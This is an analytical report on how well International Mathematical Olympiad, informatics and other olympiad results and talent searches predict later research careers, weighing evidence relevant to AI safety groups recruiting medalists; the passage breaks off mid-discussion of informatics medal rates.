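# Olympiad performance and early talent identification as predictors of research success

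## What olympiads and talent searches select, and why AI safety groups recruit from them

Science olympiads are yearly contests in which countries send teams of secondary-school students to solve hard problems in one subject. The oldest, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for algorithmic programming, began in Bulgaria in 1989. Talent searches also look for unusual ability, but they use a written test and start with students some years younger. Both keep records of names and scores, which has let economists and psychologists follow participants into adulthood and see who became a productive researcher. These findings matter to anyone who awards scholarships. They also matter to the AI safety movement, the people and organizations trying to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, because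 some of its funders and organizers argue that the field should recruit from olympiads and elite youth programs.

### How the two contests work

A country may send up to six contestants to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), all under twenty and not yet at university. On each of two consecutive days, they work alone on three problems for four and a half hours, without books or calculators. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), the problems should be new and not previously used in any other competition, so a contestant cannot simply remember a solution. Only a complete and correct proof earns full marks, but partial progress can earn partial credit. The team's leaders and a separate group of markers, whom the host organization recruits from around the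 world, assess each solution independently. They then agree on a score from 0 to 7 for each problem, which makes the maximum total 42.

A jury of team leaders then sets the medal boundaries. It may give medals to at most half the contestants unless two-thirds of its members vote for more, and it must award gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The 2026 contest, in Shanghai, drew 666 contestants from 117 countries, both records, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) lists 55 golds, 105 silvers and 189 bronzes for that year, so 349 contestants, or 52%, won medals.

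A single mark can decide the color of an IMO medal. The boundaries in 2026 were 29 for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) lists the British team's scores on each problem. One member took gold with exactly 29, from four complete solutions and one mark on another problem, while three teammates finished on 22, one short of silver. Of the team's 36 scores, 35 were 0, 1, 6 or 7, so contestants almost always either solved or nearly solved a problem, or made little progress on it.

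The IOI is smaller, with one to four contestants per country. Under the contest rules of the IOI (2026), contestants have five hours on each of two days to solve three tasks by writing programs in C++. An automatic grader runs each program on hidden test cases, with limits on running time and memory. Every task is divided into subtasks, and a program's score on a subtask is normally its score on the worst test case, so a program that fails one case outright earns nothing for that subtask even if it solves all the others. Contestants see their scores during the contest, whereas IMO contestants submit proofs and learn their scores later. IOI contestants may submit up to 50 times per task and keep their best result on each subtask.

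The IOI has six tasks worth 100 points each, for a maximum of 600. The IOI's *Regulations* (2024) set the medal boundaries so that at least a twelfth of contestants receive gold, at least a quarter receive gold or silver, and at least half receive a medal. In 2025 the IOI had 330 contestants from 84 countries and awarded 28 golds, 55 silvers and 82 bronzes, so exactly half the contestants won a medal. The 2026 contest had 375 contestants.

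### Getting onto the team

Half the people in the room win a medal, so most of the selecting has happened before anyone travels.

India selects its team for the 2027 IMO in stages, according to the Homi Bhabha Centre for Science Education's *Brochure Mathematical Olympiads 2026* (2026). The first stage is a three-hour paper of 30 questions with whole-number answers. In each region, the top 200 students in classes 8 to 11, the top 40 in class 12 and five more girls from the younger group advance to a paper of six problems that require written proofs. Each region then sends 30 of the younger students, six from class 12 and again five more girls to a national paper of four and a half hours. About 60 students qualify from that paper for a month-long training camp, where further tests determine the team of six.

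The American route has a similar shape. About 300,000 students worldwide enter the first-round competitions each year. The MAA, as the American association is known, invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on the paper for younger students, and at least the top 5% on the paper for older ones, to a harder three-hour exam. The best of those sit nine hours of proof problems over two days. A summer program and another series of tests reduce the field to six. For informatics, USACO's *2025-2026 Finalists Announced* (2026) describes three online contests, a supervised championship for the strongest Americans and a training camp at which the organizers choose four. (USACO is the USA Computing Olympiad.)

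The share of students who enter these rounds varies widely by country and subject. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) reports that about 18 million students in Brazil, some 90% of the school-age population, take part in the mathematics olympiad for public schools. In other countries and subjects, the entrants may be a small group of enthusiasts. Equal team sizes also distort selection. China and Luxembourg each have six places at the IMO, so the seventh-best student in a strong country can't compete there, however well that student could have scored.

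A medal is a poor measure of how a student ranks among all the teenagers in the world. It shows that the student had the chance to enter, kept going through several rounds and solved very hard problems under time pressure. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, use "talent" to mean this problem-solving ability in the teenage years, and leave open whether it comes from innate ability, practice or both. That seems right, because a contest score cannot distinguish a student who found the problems easy from one who had trained for five years.

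### How talent searches differ

On an ordinary school test, a very able twelve-year-old and a child who is good but not nearly as good may both get everything right, so the test doesn't measure the difference between them. Talent searches get around this ceiling by giving children a test designed for older students. The psychologist Julian Stanley began the best-known search at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1970s. Children of about twelve and thirteen took the mathematics part of the SAT, which Americans normally take at around seventeen when they apply to college. Children who had all reached the top of their school's scale got different scores on this harder test.

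A talent search selects for something rather different than an olympiad does. The child answers many short questions in one sitting and writes no proofs. There are no national teams, and researchers can set the cutoff wherever they like, such as the top 1 in 100 or the top 1 in 10,000. A child can do well without liking contest problems or having spent years on them, although someone, usually a parent or teacher, still has to sign her up. The result arrives about five years earlier than an olympiad medal, which leaves more time to help the child but also more time for her interests to change.

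### The case for recruiting medalists

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Field-building means bringing people into a research field and training them. Recruiting olympiad students is a field-building proposal that is quite old by AI safety standards.

*Reaching young math/compsci talent* (Muehlhauser, 2012) is an early proposal for this kind of recruitment. It lists things that the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, could do with more money. The institute could sponsor and attend events where young mathematicians and programmers gather, including the IMO. It could also build a network of mathematically able people already worried about existential risk, who would hold planned conversations with promising students, so that an interested student always had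 a "next person" to talk to. Finally, it could circulate write-ups of its open problems, in the hope that the mathematics would attract even students who did not think AI dangerous. The post gives no cost for the events or the network, only the note "Cost estimate in progress." Several programs have since tried versions of the plan.

Spelled out, the argument for doing this rests on four premises:

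1. Medals predict research success. A student who wins one is much more likely than other students to become a productive researcher.
2. Medals predict success in alignment research in particular, where part of the work is deciding what the problem is.
3. Early contact changes what medalists work on. Some who would have gone into pure mathematics, finance or ordinary software go into alignment instead.
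4. Reaching medalists is a better use of the money than recruiting other people, such as doctoral students or experienced engineers.

Each of these four premises could fail while the others held. Medals might predict very well who will become a number theorist but only weakly who can design a good experiment on a language model. Medalists might be superb at alignment but uninterested in it, or so interested that they would have found it without help. The whole scheme might work but cost more per researcher than a plain fellowship for graduate students. Follow-up studies of medalists who became mathematicians bear directly on only the first premise, so a funder who relies on them still needs evidence for the other three.

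### Hit rate, coverage and relative rate

The claim that medals predict research success can mean several things, and people who disagree about it are often quoting different fractions. In an invented example that shows the difference, 1,000 out of 1,000,000 students win medals. Years later, 100 of the million have become leading researchers, including 20 of the medalists.

| | Leading researchers | Everyone else | Total |
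|---|---|---|---|
| Medalists | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Non-medalists | 80 | 998,920 | 999,000 |
| All students | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of selected people who later succeed. Here it is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.

*Coverage* is the share of all later successes whom the selection had picked out. That is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

The *relative rate* is the success rate of the selected group divided by that of a stated comparison group. Among non-medalists, 80 out of 999,000 succeed, which is about 0.008%. Dividing the medalists' 2% success rate by 0.008% gives a relative rate of about 250.

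All three figures describe the same million people. Medalists are 250 times as likely as other students to become leading researchers, yet 98% of medalists never do, and 80% of leading researchers had no medal. An enthusiast can cite the first figure and a skeptic the other two without contradicting each other. Medalists are such a small group that most leading researchers come from outside it, even though each medalist has a far better chance of becoming one.

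The hit rate also has a ceiling. If a contest awards 1,000 medals and there are only 100 future leading researchers to find, its hit rate cannot exceed 10%, even if all 100 win medals. A low hit rate may therefore reflect how rare the outcome is more than how bad the contest is, and a looser definition of success, such as earning a doctorate, will raise it without any change in the students.

The relative rate depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose that 10,000 of the non-medalists had reached a national final, and that 40 of the 80 other leaders were among them. Medalists are only five times as likely to succeed as these finalists, whose success rate is 0.4%, but 250 times as likely as non-medalists overall. The smaller number is usually more useful to a recruiter, because the realistic alternative to a medalist is another very strong student and hardly ever a random teenager.

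A recruiter who approached all 11,000 medalists and finalists would reach 60 of the 100 future leaders instead of 20, but the hit rate would fall from 2% to about 0.5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of approaching each student. Mailing a book to 11,000 people is feasible, but flying them all to a summer camp would be much harder.

### Prediction and causation

A medal can predict a research career without causing it, because the ability and practice that win a contest may also produce good research later. But a medal may also help a career directly. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan wins 1 gold, 2 silvers in International Olympiad in Informatics* reports that medalists in Taiwan receive cash and can gain direct admission to relevant university departments. The Homi Bhabha Centre for Science Education tells Indian students that olympiads bring no direct career benefits, but it also calls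 them a stimulus to begin a career in science or mathematics, which is a causal claim too. Agarwal and Gaule note that scores could track later research even if they contained no information about talent, as long as doing well at the contest helped a career. They examine this with a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, here the mark that earns a medal. A recruiter who only wants to find able students doesn't need to know whether medals help careers, since prediction is enough. The premise about early contact, however, is a claim about what recruiters cause. A list of former participants who now work on alignment cannot establish it, because students who sign up for such a program may well have been planning to enter the field already. A funder needs to know the program's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened with it and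 what would have happened without it. If ten participants enter the field and eight would have done so anyway, the program has added two.

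## Mathematical Olympiad medalists in later research

Mathematics supplies the best evidence for the first premise, that medals predict research success. Agarwal and Gaule looked up what everyone who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000, with or without a medal, had done in mathematics by 2015. They counted repeat competitors once, at their last contest, which left 4,710 people. Starting from contestants makes it possible to see how many medalists never did any mathematics again, whereas a study that starts from famous mathematicians and looks back for medals can only measure what share of them won one.

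The two economists matched the names to doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer record of more than 200,000 mathematicians, and to papers and citations in MathSciNet, an index of mathematical publications. They also noted who had given an invited talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honor in the field, and who had won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics.

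Most participants did not become mathematicians. About 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics, roughly a third of them at a top-ten department. Among medalists, 32% earned one, according to the 2018 working-paper version of Agarwal and Gaule's study. The 4,710 participants together wrote more than 15,000 papers, an average of 3.3 each, but output was very uneven, and one person wrote 264.

### What an extra point predicts

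Agarwal and Gaule then asked how closely these careers followed contest scores. They ran one regression for each of six outcomes:

$$Y_{it} = \beta\,\text{IMOscore}_{it} + \delta X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the outcome for person $i$, who last competed in year $t$, such as whether they earned a doctorate. $X_{it}$ adjusts separately for each contest year and each country, so an easy year or a country with excellent universities can't produce the result by itself. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the outcome that score, year and country don't explain. The main quantity of interest is $\beta$, the difference in outcome associated with one more point in the score.

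| Outcome | Average participant | Difference per extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics doctorate | 21.9% | +1.0 percentage point |
| Doctorate at a top-ten department | 6.8% | +0.5 percentage points |
| Mathematics papers | 3.3 | about +2.6% |
| Citations to those papers | 34.6 | about +4.3% |
| Invited congress talk | 0.9% | +0.12 percentage points |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points |

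The percentages for papers and citations are approximate because the regression uses the logarithm of one plus the count. One is added because many participants never published in mathematics, and zero has no logarithm. An increase in this measure can reflect more people publishing, more papers from those who publish, or both.

In 2026 the lowest gold medal score was 13 points above the lowest bronze medal score. In the regression, a score 13 points higher is associated with a chance of earning a mathematics doctorate about 13 percentage points higher, which is a large difference when the average is 22%.

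The score is nevertheless a weak predictor of any one student's research success. In the working paper, Agarwal and Gaule report that scores alone explain around 8% of the variation in doctorates, papers and citations. The rest comes from everything else about a person's life, including whether they wanted to be a mathematician.

High scorers might publish more only because they are more likely to enter mathematics, so the working paper repeats the analysis on the roughly 1,000 participants who earned mathematics doctorates. Among them, each extra point is still associated with about 2.4% more papers and 4% more citations. In comparisons between people who competed in the same year and attended the same graduate school, the figures fall to about 1.7% and 2.8%. The score therefore contains some information that doctoral admissions decisions don't already reflect.

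Points on harder problems predict later research success more strongly than points on easier ones. The third and sixth problems at each IMO are normally the hardest. Before the 1988 contest, four leading Australian number theorists were asked to spend six hours on the sixth problem, and none solved it, but eleven contestants did. In their online appendix, Agarwal and Gaule separate points on these two problems from points on the other four. An extra point on an easier problem is associated with a 0.9 percentage point increase in the share of contestants who take a doctorate, compared with 1.3 percentage points for a harder problem. The association with invited congress talks is almost twice as strong for points on the harder problems, and the association with Fields Medals is more than three times as strong. The columns for papers and citations seem to be swapped in the appendix, but this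 does not affect the conclusion because the coefficients for the harder problems are about 1.8 times as large in both. The difference for doctorates could be due to chance on its own, but the pattern is believable because it holds across all six outcomes.

Among the 371 gold medalists in the sample, each extra point is also associated with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, over three times the increase for all participants. Among silver medalists, the relationship is close to zero. There is no obvious reason why silver medalists would be an exception, and their narrow range of scores may contain too little variation to measure the relationship well.

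### Gold medalists and the Fields Medal

The most quoted result in Agarwal and Gaule's paper is that an IMO gold medalist is fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a doctoral graduate of a top-ten mathematics department is.

This relative rate compares 145 gold medalists who later earned a doctorate in mathematics with 9,049 people who earned theirs between 1990 and 2010 at the ten departments that led the 2010 Shanghai ranking, among them Princeton, Berkeley, Cambridge and Paris 6. The comparison is fairer in one way because both groups had chosen mathematics and finished their training. But it excludes the other 226 gold medalists, most of whom have no mathematics doctorate.

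The ratio rests on very few Fields medalists. The regression in the working paper puts the gold medalists' rate about 3.3 percentage points above that of other mathematics graduates, or about five people out of 145. A ratio of fifty then implies around six winners among the 9,049 top-ten graduates. Each winner in the gold group accounts for about ten of the fifty, so with one fewer, the headline ratio would have been forty. The standard error on the 3.3 points is 1.5, which gives a 95% range from about half a point to just over six. An earlier draft, *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), gave the same ratio as two orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundred. The evidence supports describing gold medalists as "far more likely" to win, but five people are too few to support a figure as exact as fifty.

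A recruiter at the contest can't know which gold medalists will finish a doctorate, so the relevant rate is the one for all 371 of them. Only five, or 1.3%, won a Fields Medal, compared with 3.4% of those who finished a doctorate. The lower rate is still about twenty times that of graduates of top-ten doctoral programs, which is remarkable for a selection made when the winners were teenagers.

Among people with mathematics doctorates, silver and bronze medalists publish nearly as much as gold medalists, and both groups publish far more than other graduates. The color of the medal matters more for the highest achievements. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that gold medalists are about 8 percentage points more likely than other graduates to give an invited congress talk, compared with 3.7 points for silver and bronze medalists. The average chance for all graduates is 0.4%. They suggest that talent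 may matter more for exceptional research than for routine work. These figures fit that suggestion, but there is less evidence for rarer outcomes.

IMO medalists also make up a large share of Fields Medal winners. According to the working paper, 14 of the 26 people who received Fields Medals from 1994 to 2018 were former IMO medalists. The IMO (2026) announced that two of the four 2026 winners had competed. Yu Deng won gold in 2006, and Jacob Tsimerman won gold in 2003 and again, with a perfect score, in 2004. The announcement does not list the other two winners, John Pardon and Hong Wang, as former contestants. Neither count includes the 2022 prizes. About half the winners is a remarkable share for a contest that a few hundred teenagers enter each year, but a search limited to IMO medalists would have missed the other half.

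The Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under 40, which probably exaggerates the link between olympiad success and later research success. Someone who trains for contests at fifteen and finishes a doctorate at 25 has about fifteen years to do work that could win the medal, while someone who comes to mathematics from a different subject and finishes at 32 has about eight. Olympiad medalists are early starters almost by definition, so the age limit favors them over late starters of the same eventual quality. How much this inflates the ratio is unknown.

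The other measures have a milder version of the same problem. Agarwal and Gaule counted papers and citations until 2015, when contestants from 2000 were in their early thirties. They chose these cohorts so that everyone had at least fifteen years after the contest, and 90% of the participants who took mathematics doctorates had done so within thirteen years. Fifteen years is enough time to see who becomes a mathematician, but it doesn't cover a whole career.

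### Whether the medal itself helps

Some of this pattern could come from medals helping careers directly. Agarwal and Gaule test the effect of the medal with a regression discontinuity, though they can't do the same for scoring well.

At the 2000 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold medal required 30 points, silver 21 and bronze 11. Contestants who score 29 and 30 are about equally good, but only the one with 30 can list a gold medal on a CV. Contestants can't aim for a cutoff because they don't know it while they are working on the problems. So if medals advance careers, people who just reached a cutoff should do noticeably better than people who just missed it, by more than a one-point difference in score would predict.

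Agarwal and Gaule calculated how far above or below each of the three medal boundaries every participant had finished. They kept those within eight to ten points of a boundary, depending on the outcome studied, and pooled the three sets to get a larger sample. They then fitted one straight line to the people below a boundary and another to those above. The gap between the lines at the boundary is the estimated effect of a medal, or of a better medal. One person can appear more than once, for instance just above the silver boundary and well below the gold one, and the standard errors account for this.

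Reaching the medal boundary is associated with a small rise in the chance of a mathematics doctorate, 1.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.5. The estimated increases in papers and citations are also small, at about 1% each. An ordinary extra point near the boundary is associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the chance of a doctorate, so a medal is associated with about the same rise as one and a half extra points.

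However, these estimates are imprecise enough that a small but useful effect of winning a medal might have been missed, although one large enough to transform careers would have shown up. The 95% range for doctorates runs from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 6.3, and the range for papers runs from about 12% fewer to 17% more.

Estimates for single boundaries are less informative. Few people are near the gold boundary, so the effect on doctorates there could be anything from a fall of 30 percentage points to a rise of 32. At the bronze boundary, a medal appears to reduce the chance of a doctorate by 11 percentage points (standard error 5). This is statistically significant, but there is no matching fall in papers. The fitted line below the boundary is also unusually steep, rising four percentage points per score point. It therefore predicts a very high doctorate rate at the cutoff,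 which makes the bronze medalists' rate look low. Chance or a poor fit seems a likelier explanation than bronze medals causing people to leave mathematics.

The working paper also tests the effect of the honorable mention, which the organizers introduced in the late 1980s for contestants who miss a medal but solve one problem perfectly. Agarwal and Gaule compared recipients with earlier non-medalists who had solved one problem perfectly before the award existed, and used other non-medalists to allow for changes over time. They found no significant effect, and all four estimates were slightly negative.

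These results favor the view that scores predict careers because of traits the students already have. But the tests measure only the effect of the award. They compare people who all reached the IMO, so they can't show the effects of training camps or of spending two weeks as a teenager among others who loved mathematics. Those experiences might change careers a great deal, for medalists and non-medalists alike.

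### Equal scores, unequal careers

Olympiad participants with the same score had different research records depending on the income of the country they had represented. Agarwal and Gaule compared participants who had the same score in the same year, grouping their countries by the World Bank's income categories for 2000. Those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. This gap implies that scores measure research potential imperfectly, that other factors affect research output, or both.

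| Home country | Mathematics doctorate, in percentage points | Top-ten doctorate, in percentage points | Papers, log scale | Citations, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −15.2 | −3.1 | −0.337 | −0.560 |
| Lower middle income | −10.1 | −2.2 | −0.194 | −0.321 |
| Upper middle income | −4.0 | −2.5 | −0.083 | −0.171 |

*Differences from participants from high-income countries with the same score.*

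The 34% and 56% figures come from reading the table's logarithmic values directly as percentages, which works for small differences but exaggerates large ones. An exact conversion gives 29% and 43%, which apply to one plus the count. The gap is still large. The low-income penalty for doctorates is about the same size as the difference associated with scoring 15 fewer points.

One of several possible explanations is that students in poorer countries may enter contests to win a university place or otherwise get ahead, and care less about mathematics for its own sake. Agarwal and Gaule raise this possibility but have no data on motives.

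The working paper tests whether students in poorer countries train more intensively, which could mean that the same score reflects less underlying ability. It measures training by previous IMO participation, since returning contestants have gone through more camps. About a quarter of all participants had competed more than once, and participants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to have done so than equal scorers from rich ones, so on this measure they had less training. The measure is rough, because a student can train very hard for a single contest, and a country with many strong candidates may send a new team each year.

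There is better evidence that weak universities at home help explain why participants from low-income countries are less likely to earn a doctorate. Agarwal and Gaule found an overall gap of 15.2 percentage points, of which doctorates taken at home accounted for 14.8 points and doctorates taken abroad for only 0.4. The overall gap falls to 11.2 points when the regression also accounts for how much mathematics the home country publishes, so local research capacity seems to explain about a quarter of it. Much of the rest may be due to money, since a student who has to support a family may not be able to spend five years on a doctorate, even a good one.

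Among people who finished a mathematics doctorate, the gap in papers is smaller and statistically uncertain, and among those who attended the same graduate school there is no clear gap. Most of the loss seems to happen before the doctorate.

In *Career paths of the International Mathematics Olympiad (IMO) medalists*, Yuret (2024) used internet searches to trace the careers of 2,785 medalists who competed from 1986 to 2005. Their chance of becoming an academic mathematician did not depend on their home country's income, although medalists from richer countries went on to have better academic records. This partly differs from Agarwal and Gaule's finding that medalists from low-income countries were 11 percentage points less likely to work in academic mathematics than medalists from rich countries with the same scores.

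The results may differ partly because Yuret's medalists are more recent. In the working paper, the doctorate gap for participants from low-income countries shrinks from about 24 percentage points among those who last competed in the 1980s to about 13 among those who last competed in the 1990s. However, Agarwal and Gaule found no narrowing among gold medalists. The separate searches used in the two studies may also have contributed, since medalists from poorer countries are harder to find online. In both studies, medalists from richer countries have stronger research records.

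The gap between IMO participants from poorer and richer countries matters to a recruiter because it suggests that some very able people are leaving research for reasons unrelated to ability. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that participants as a group would produce about 10% more papers and collect 17% more citations if those from poorer countries did as well as those from rich ones. They could not estimate the cost of closing the gap, though a few fellowships would cost much less than building good mathematics departments. The estimate also doesn't account for competition, since a new arrival at a top department may take a place that another good mathematician would have filled. It covers only students who reached the IMO, leaving out everyone who never had the chance to enter.

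### Where medalists work

The data on doctorates and papers do not show what the other medalists are doing. For the working paper, Agarwal and Gaule searched by hand for the current jobs of all 2,272 medalists in their sample. They found no online profile for 46% of them, and the results differ considerably depending on how one counts these medalists.

| Current work | Share of all medalists | Share of those with a profile |
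|---|---|---|
| Academic mathematics | 24% | 44% |
| Other academic fields | 13% | 23% |
| Information technology | 9% | 17% |
| Finance | 5% | 8% |
| Other work | 4% | 7% |
| No online profile | 46% | – |

The search probably found nearly all the academics, because they have university web pages and publication lists, so the first column is the better guide for academic work. Its figures are too low for industry, because a programmer or trader can easily have no public profile. Medalists with lower scores and those from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were more likely to be in the missing half. Success rates calculated only from the people found therefore overstate how successful the average medalist is.

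The medalists in Yuret's study had similar destinations. Most had studied mathematics, and most of those who became academics specialized in it. More than three-quarters of the jobs outside academia were in software or in economics and finance. About half of the medalists worked abroad, often after studying there. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) educated more foreign medalists than any country except the United States. Countries in the same region with similar incomes differed widely in how many of their medalists studied abroad, so a recruiter can't assume that medalists everywhere face the same choices.

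Nearly all these medalists are men. In 2018 women made up only 10% of IMO participants, so studies of the IMO provide little evidence about how women's careers develop after a contest. Yuret's *Career Paths of European Girls’ Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) Medalists* (2026) examines a separate contest, which began in 2012 and takes up to four girls from each country. Yuret matched each EGMO medalist with male IMO participants and compared what they did next. The EGMO medalists were less likely than the men to study mathematics as undergraduates, complete a doctorate or publish.

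Those three differences were no longer statistically significant when Yuret looked only at girls who had also competed at the IMO. They may have arisen because the first comparison set girls from a less selective contest against boys from a more selective one, since a country's four best girls might not include anyone who would make its IMO team. Or the differences may be real, but the smaller group had too few people to detect them. The girls' contest began only in 2012, so many of its medalists are still too young to have much of a research record.

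Newer projects have traced far more people, with less certainty about each. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, wrote a program that searched the web for about 18,000 medalists from the mathematics, informatics and physics olympiads of the past 25 years and found roughly half. Of those who had finished their studies, 36% were in academia, 22% in software and technology companies and 12% in finance, while 5% had founded companies, according to 听雨's Chinese-language report *IMO/IOI奖牌得主18000人追踪* (2026). Das counted 47 medalists at the trading firm Jane Street, 38 at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic. He calculated that medalists were 1,500 times as likely as other people to become billionaires.

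That last figure spread widely, but the researcher Kareem Carr objected that people who have done well are easier to find online, so the half who weren't traced probably had more ordinary careers. Das accepted this but thought the general direction would hold. That is probably true for billionaires, since few of them escape notice, but the bias is a bigger problem for the job percentages. If academics are as easy to find as Agarwal and Gaule believe, the 36% of the traced half who are academics could be as little as 18% of the whole group.

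China has been the most successful country in the history of the IMO, but it barely appears in Das's results because the program had trouble telling Chinese names apart. 听雨, a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, had more success by tracing only the Chinese and American IMO teams from 2006 to 2016. The user reports that 39 of 43 Chinese contestants earned doctorates and 20 worked in academia. Seven had gone to quantitative trading funds, all after finishing a doctorate, whereas Americans who left academia tended to go straight into technology or finance after their first degree.

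Medalists' choices may also be changing. In *Where have the International Math Olympiad Gold Medallists Ended Up?*, the blogger xquant found that 75% to 95% of gold medalists from the late 1990s had gone on to doctorates, depending on the year, compared with 60% to 80% of those from the early 2010s. The blogger's best guess is that technology and finance have become more attractive. Both ranges are far above the share of gold medalists Agarwal and Gaule found with mathematics doctorates, which was roughly 40%. Doctorates in other subjects explain part of the difference, and the two searches may have treated untraceable people differently. When xquant and Yuret searched for the same medalists, xquant found more people from Eastern Europe and fewer from Japan and Korea. A fall of fifteen percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but some of it could come from changes in who is easy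 to find.

Most of the strongest evidence also relies on a narrow definition of success. In Agarwal and Gaule's main results, a medalist who became a leading computer scientist or biologist counts as having no mathematics doctorate and possibly no papers. Because 13% of medalists hold academic jobs outside mathematics, leaving out their research makes medals look like poorer predictors of research in general than they are. It could also distort comparisons between countries if students in some places are more likely to go into engineering or medicine.

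In *Hard Problems*, a set of conference slides, Lyu (2025) traced 172 award winners from the American national olympiad and counted doctorates in applied mathematics, physics, computer science and economics as well as pure mathematics. Nearly half had one, and about 43% had become professors. The gold medalists, who before 2022 were the top twelve each year, were significantly more likely than the next twelve to take such a doctorate and stay in academia. These students were among the best two dozen each year in one rich country, so their rates should be higher than those of IMO participants worldwide, whichever fields are counted.

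Lyu also followed 783 people who had won awards in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American university students. Of those who placed in the top five, 78% earned doctorates and 45% later won research funding from the US National Science Foundation. Among those whose best result was an honorable mention, the figures were 52% and 15%. Lyu reports no significant pattern by rank, and the rates do not fall steadily between sixth and twenty-fifth place. However, the gap between the top five and the honorable mentions is too large to attribute to chance.

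## Informatics and the other science olympiads

Informatics is closer to AI research than olympiad mathematics is, but much less is known about what its medalists go on to do. The main evidence comes from *Finding Young Einsteins*, in which Agarwal and colleagues compare the mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology olympiads. In the newest version (September 2025), they report that medalists from the five olympiads, about 1,000 students a year, later win 10% of the world's most prestigious science prizes. They win these prizes at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Among IMO gold medalists, 3 in 100 win a major prize, 60 times the rate for MIT graduates.

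All of these figures were lower in the November 2024 draft. In that version, olympiad alumni won 5% of the prizes, at 10 times the universities' rate, and about 1 in 50 IMO gold medalists won one, 40 times MIT's rate. A few more years of awards can't explain the difference, because olympiad alumni would have had to win roughly a third of the newer prizes to double their overall share. The list of prizes has probably changed. The set of medalists may have changed too, since the implied rate for MIT graduates is about 1 in 2,000 in both versions. The detailed results by contest and medal come from the 2024 draft, so they are best read as the more cautious of the two estimates.

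### How the study works

For the draft, Agarwal and colleagues used published results to list all 37,244 people, from 141 countries, who took part in the five olympiads between 1959 and 2022. They also listed 126 scientific prizes (124 by the appendix's count), including the Nobel Prizes and many less famous awards. Each prize needed a Wikipedia page with an average of at least five views a day, or two for awards to researchers in early or mid-career. They then looked up who had won each prize since 2010, where the winners had been undergraduates and whether they had competed at an olympiad.

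The draft's figure of 2,125 prizewinners is a count of awards. According to the appendix, 1,744 people won 2,124 awards. The stated period is 2010 to 2023, but data collection stopped in November 2022.

The comparison group is about 813,000 undergraduates who entered ten leading universities, including Harvard, Cambridge, MIT and Caltech, between 1980 and 2009. About one in 4,150 of them won a prize. This comparison exaggerates the medalists' advantage because the group includes history and law students, who had no realistic chance of winning a science prize, and because its youngest members were only about 31 when data collection ended. Caltech is a fairer comparison because most of its students study science or engineering. One in 862 of them won a prize. An IMO gold medalist was about 15 times as likely to win as a Caltech graduate and about 70 times as likely as a graduate of the ten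 universities overall.

The main regression includes 21,243 medalists, more than half of everyone who had competed since 1959, so it seems to count people who won medals as recently as 2022. Hardly any of these recent medalists could have won a scientific prize yet, so the regression probably also understates medalists' success.

Agarwal and Gaule, two of the three authors, belong to the Global Talent Fund. The Fund's founders write in the IMF's *The Talent Equation* (2025) that it supports organizations in more than 30 countries. They also created Backing Invisible Geniuses, which gives olympiad medalists scholarships, mentoring and research opportunities. The Fund has an interest in the finding, because evidence that medalists become great scientists supports the case that this program is a good use of donors' money.

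Anyone can repeat the count, because the contest results and prize lists are public, and Agarwal and colleagues report plainly that some olympiads predict prizes poorly. But the choice of comparison group can change a ratio by a factor of five, and the headline comparisons are flattering. Advocates have also used weaker evidence. One argument for funding medalists, in an essay from the Center for Global Development, is that half of OpenAI's founders had early success in science olympiads. That figure describes the founders of one very unusual company and doesn't show how many medalists achieve anything similar.

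### Prizes and doctorates by contest

| Olympiad | Prizes won by former participants | Top 100 scorers in 2000 who earned a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | about 88 | 65% |
| Informatics | 10 | 46% |
| Physics | 9 | 66% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 66% |
| Biology | 0 | 48% |

Mathematics accounts for 82% of the prizes that olympiad participants won. IMO participants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, which is more than informatics or physics participants won in all fields combined. But the IMO has many more alumni, so an individual IMO participant was not necessarily more likely to win a prize.

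IMO medalists of any color were about 31 times as likely to win a prize as the university graduates, and IOI medalists about 11 times as likely. The estimate for physics medalists is about three times, but it is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. These multiples are the regression coefficients plus one, because each coefficient measures how far a group's rate exceeds the graduates' rate. Agarwal and colleagues found no clear link between chemistry or biology medals and prizes. Since the comparison is with graduates of the world's best universities, a medalist who is no more likely than they are to win a prize may still be a very promising scientist.

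Gold medals predict prizes better than silver or bronze. Across the five contests, gold medalists won prizes at about 28 times the universities' rate, silver medalists at about 9 times and bronze medalists at 5.5 times. Agarwal and Gaule similarly found that people with higher IMO scores tend to have more successful careers in mathematics.

The figures for individual informatics medals are less reliable, because the draft contains three versions of them. In the text, one in roughly 150 IOI *bronze* medalists wins a prize, the same as for IMO silver. In the accompanying chart, IOI *gold* comes second only to IMO gold, apparently at one in 147, and bronze is well below it. The regression puts IOI gold lower, behind IMO silver. Multiplying the universities' rate of one in 4,150 by the full multiple for each medal gives an approximate rate:

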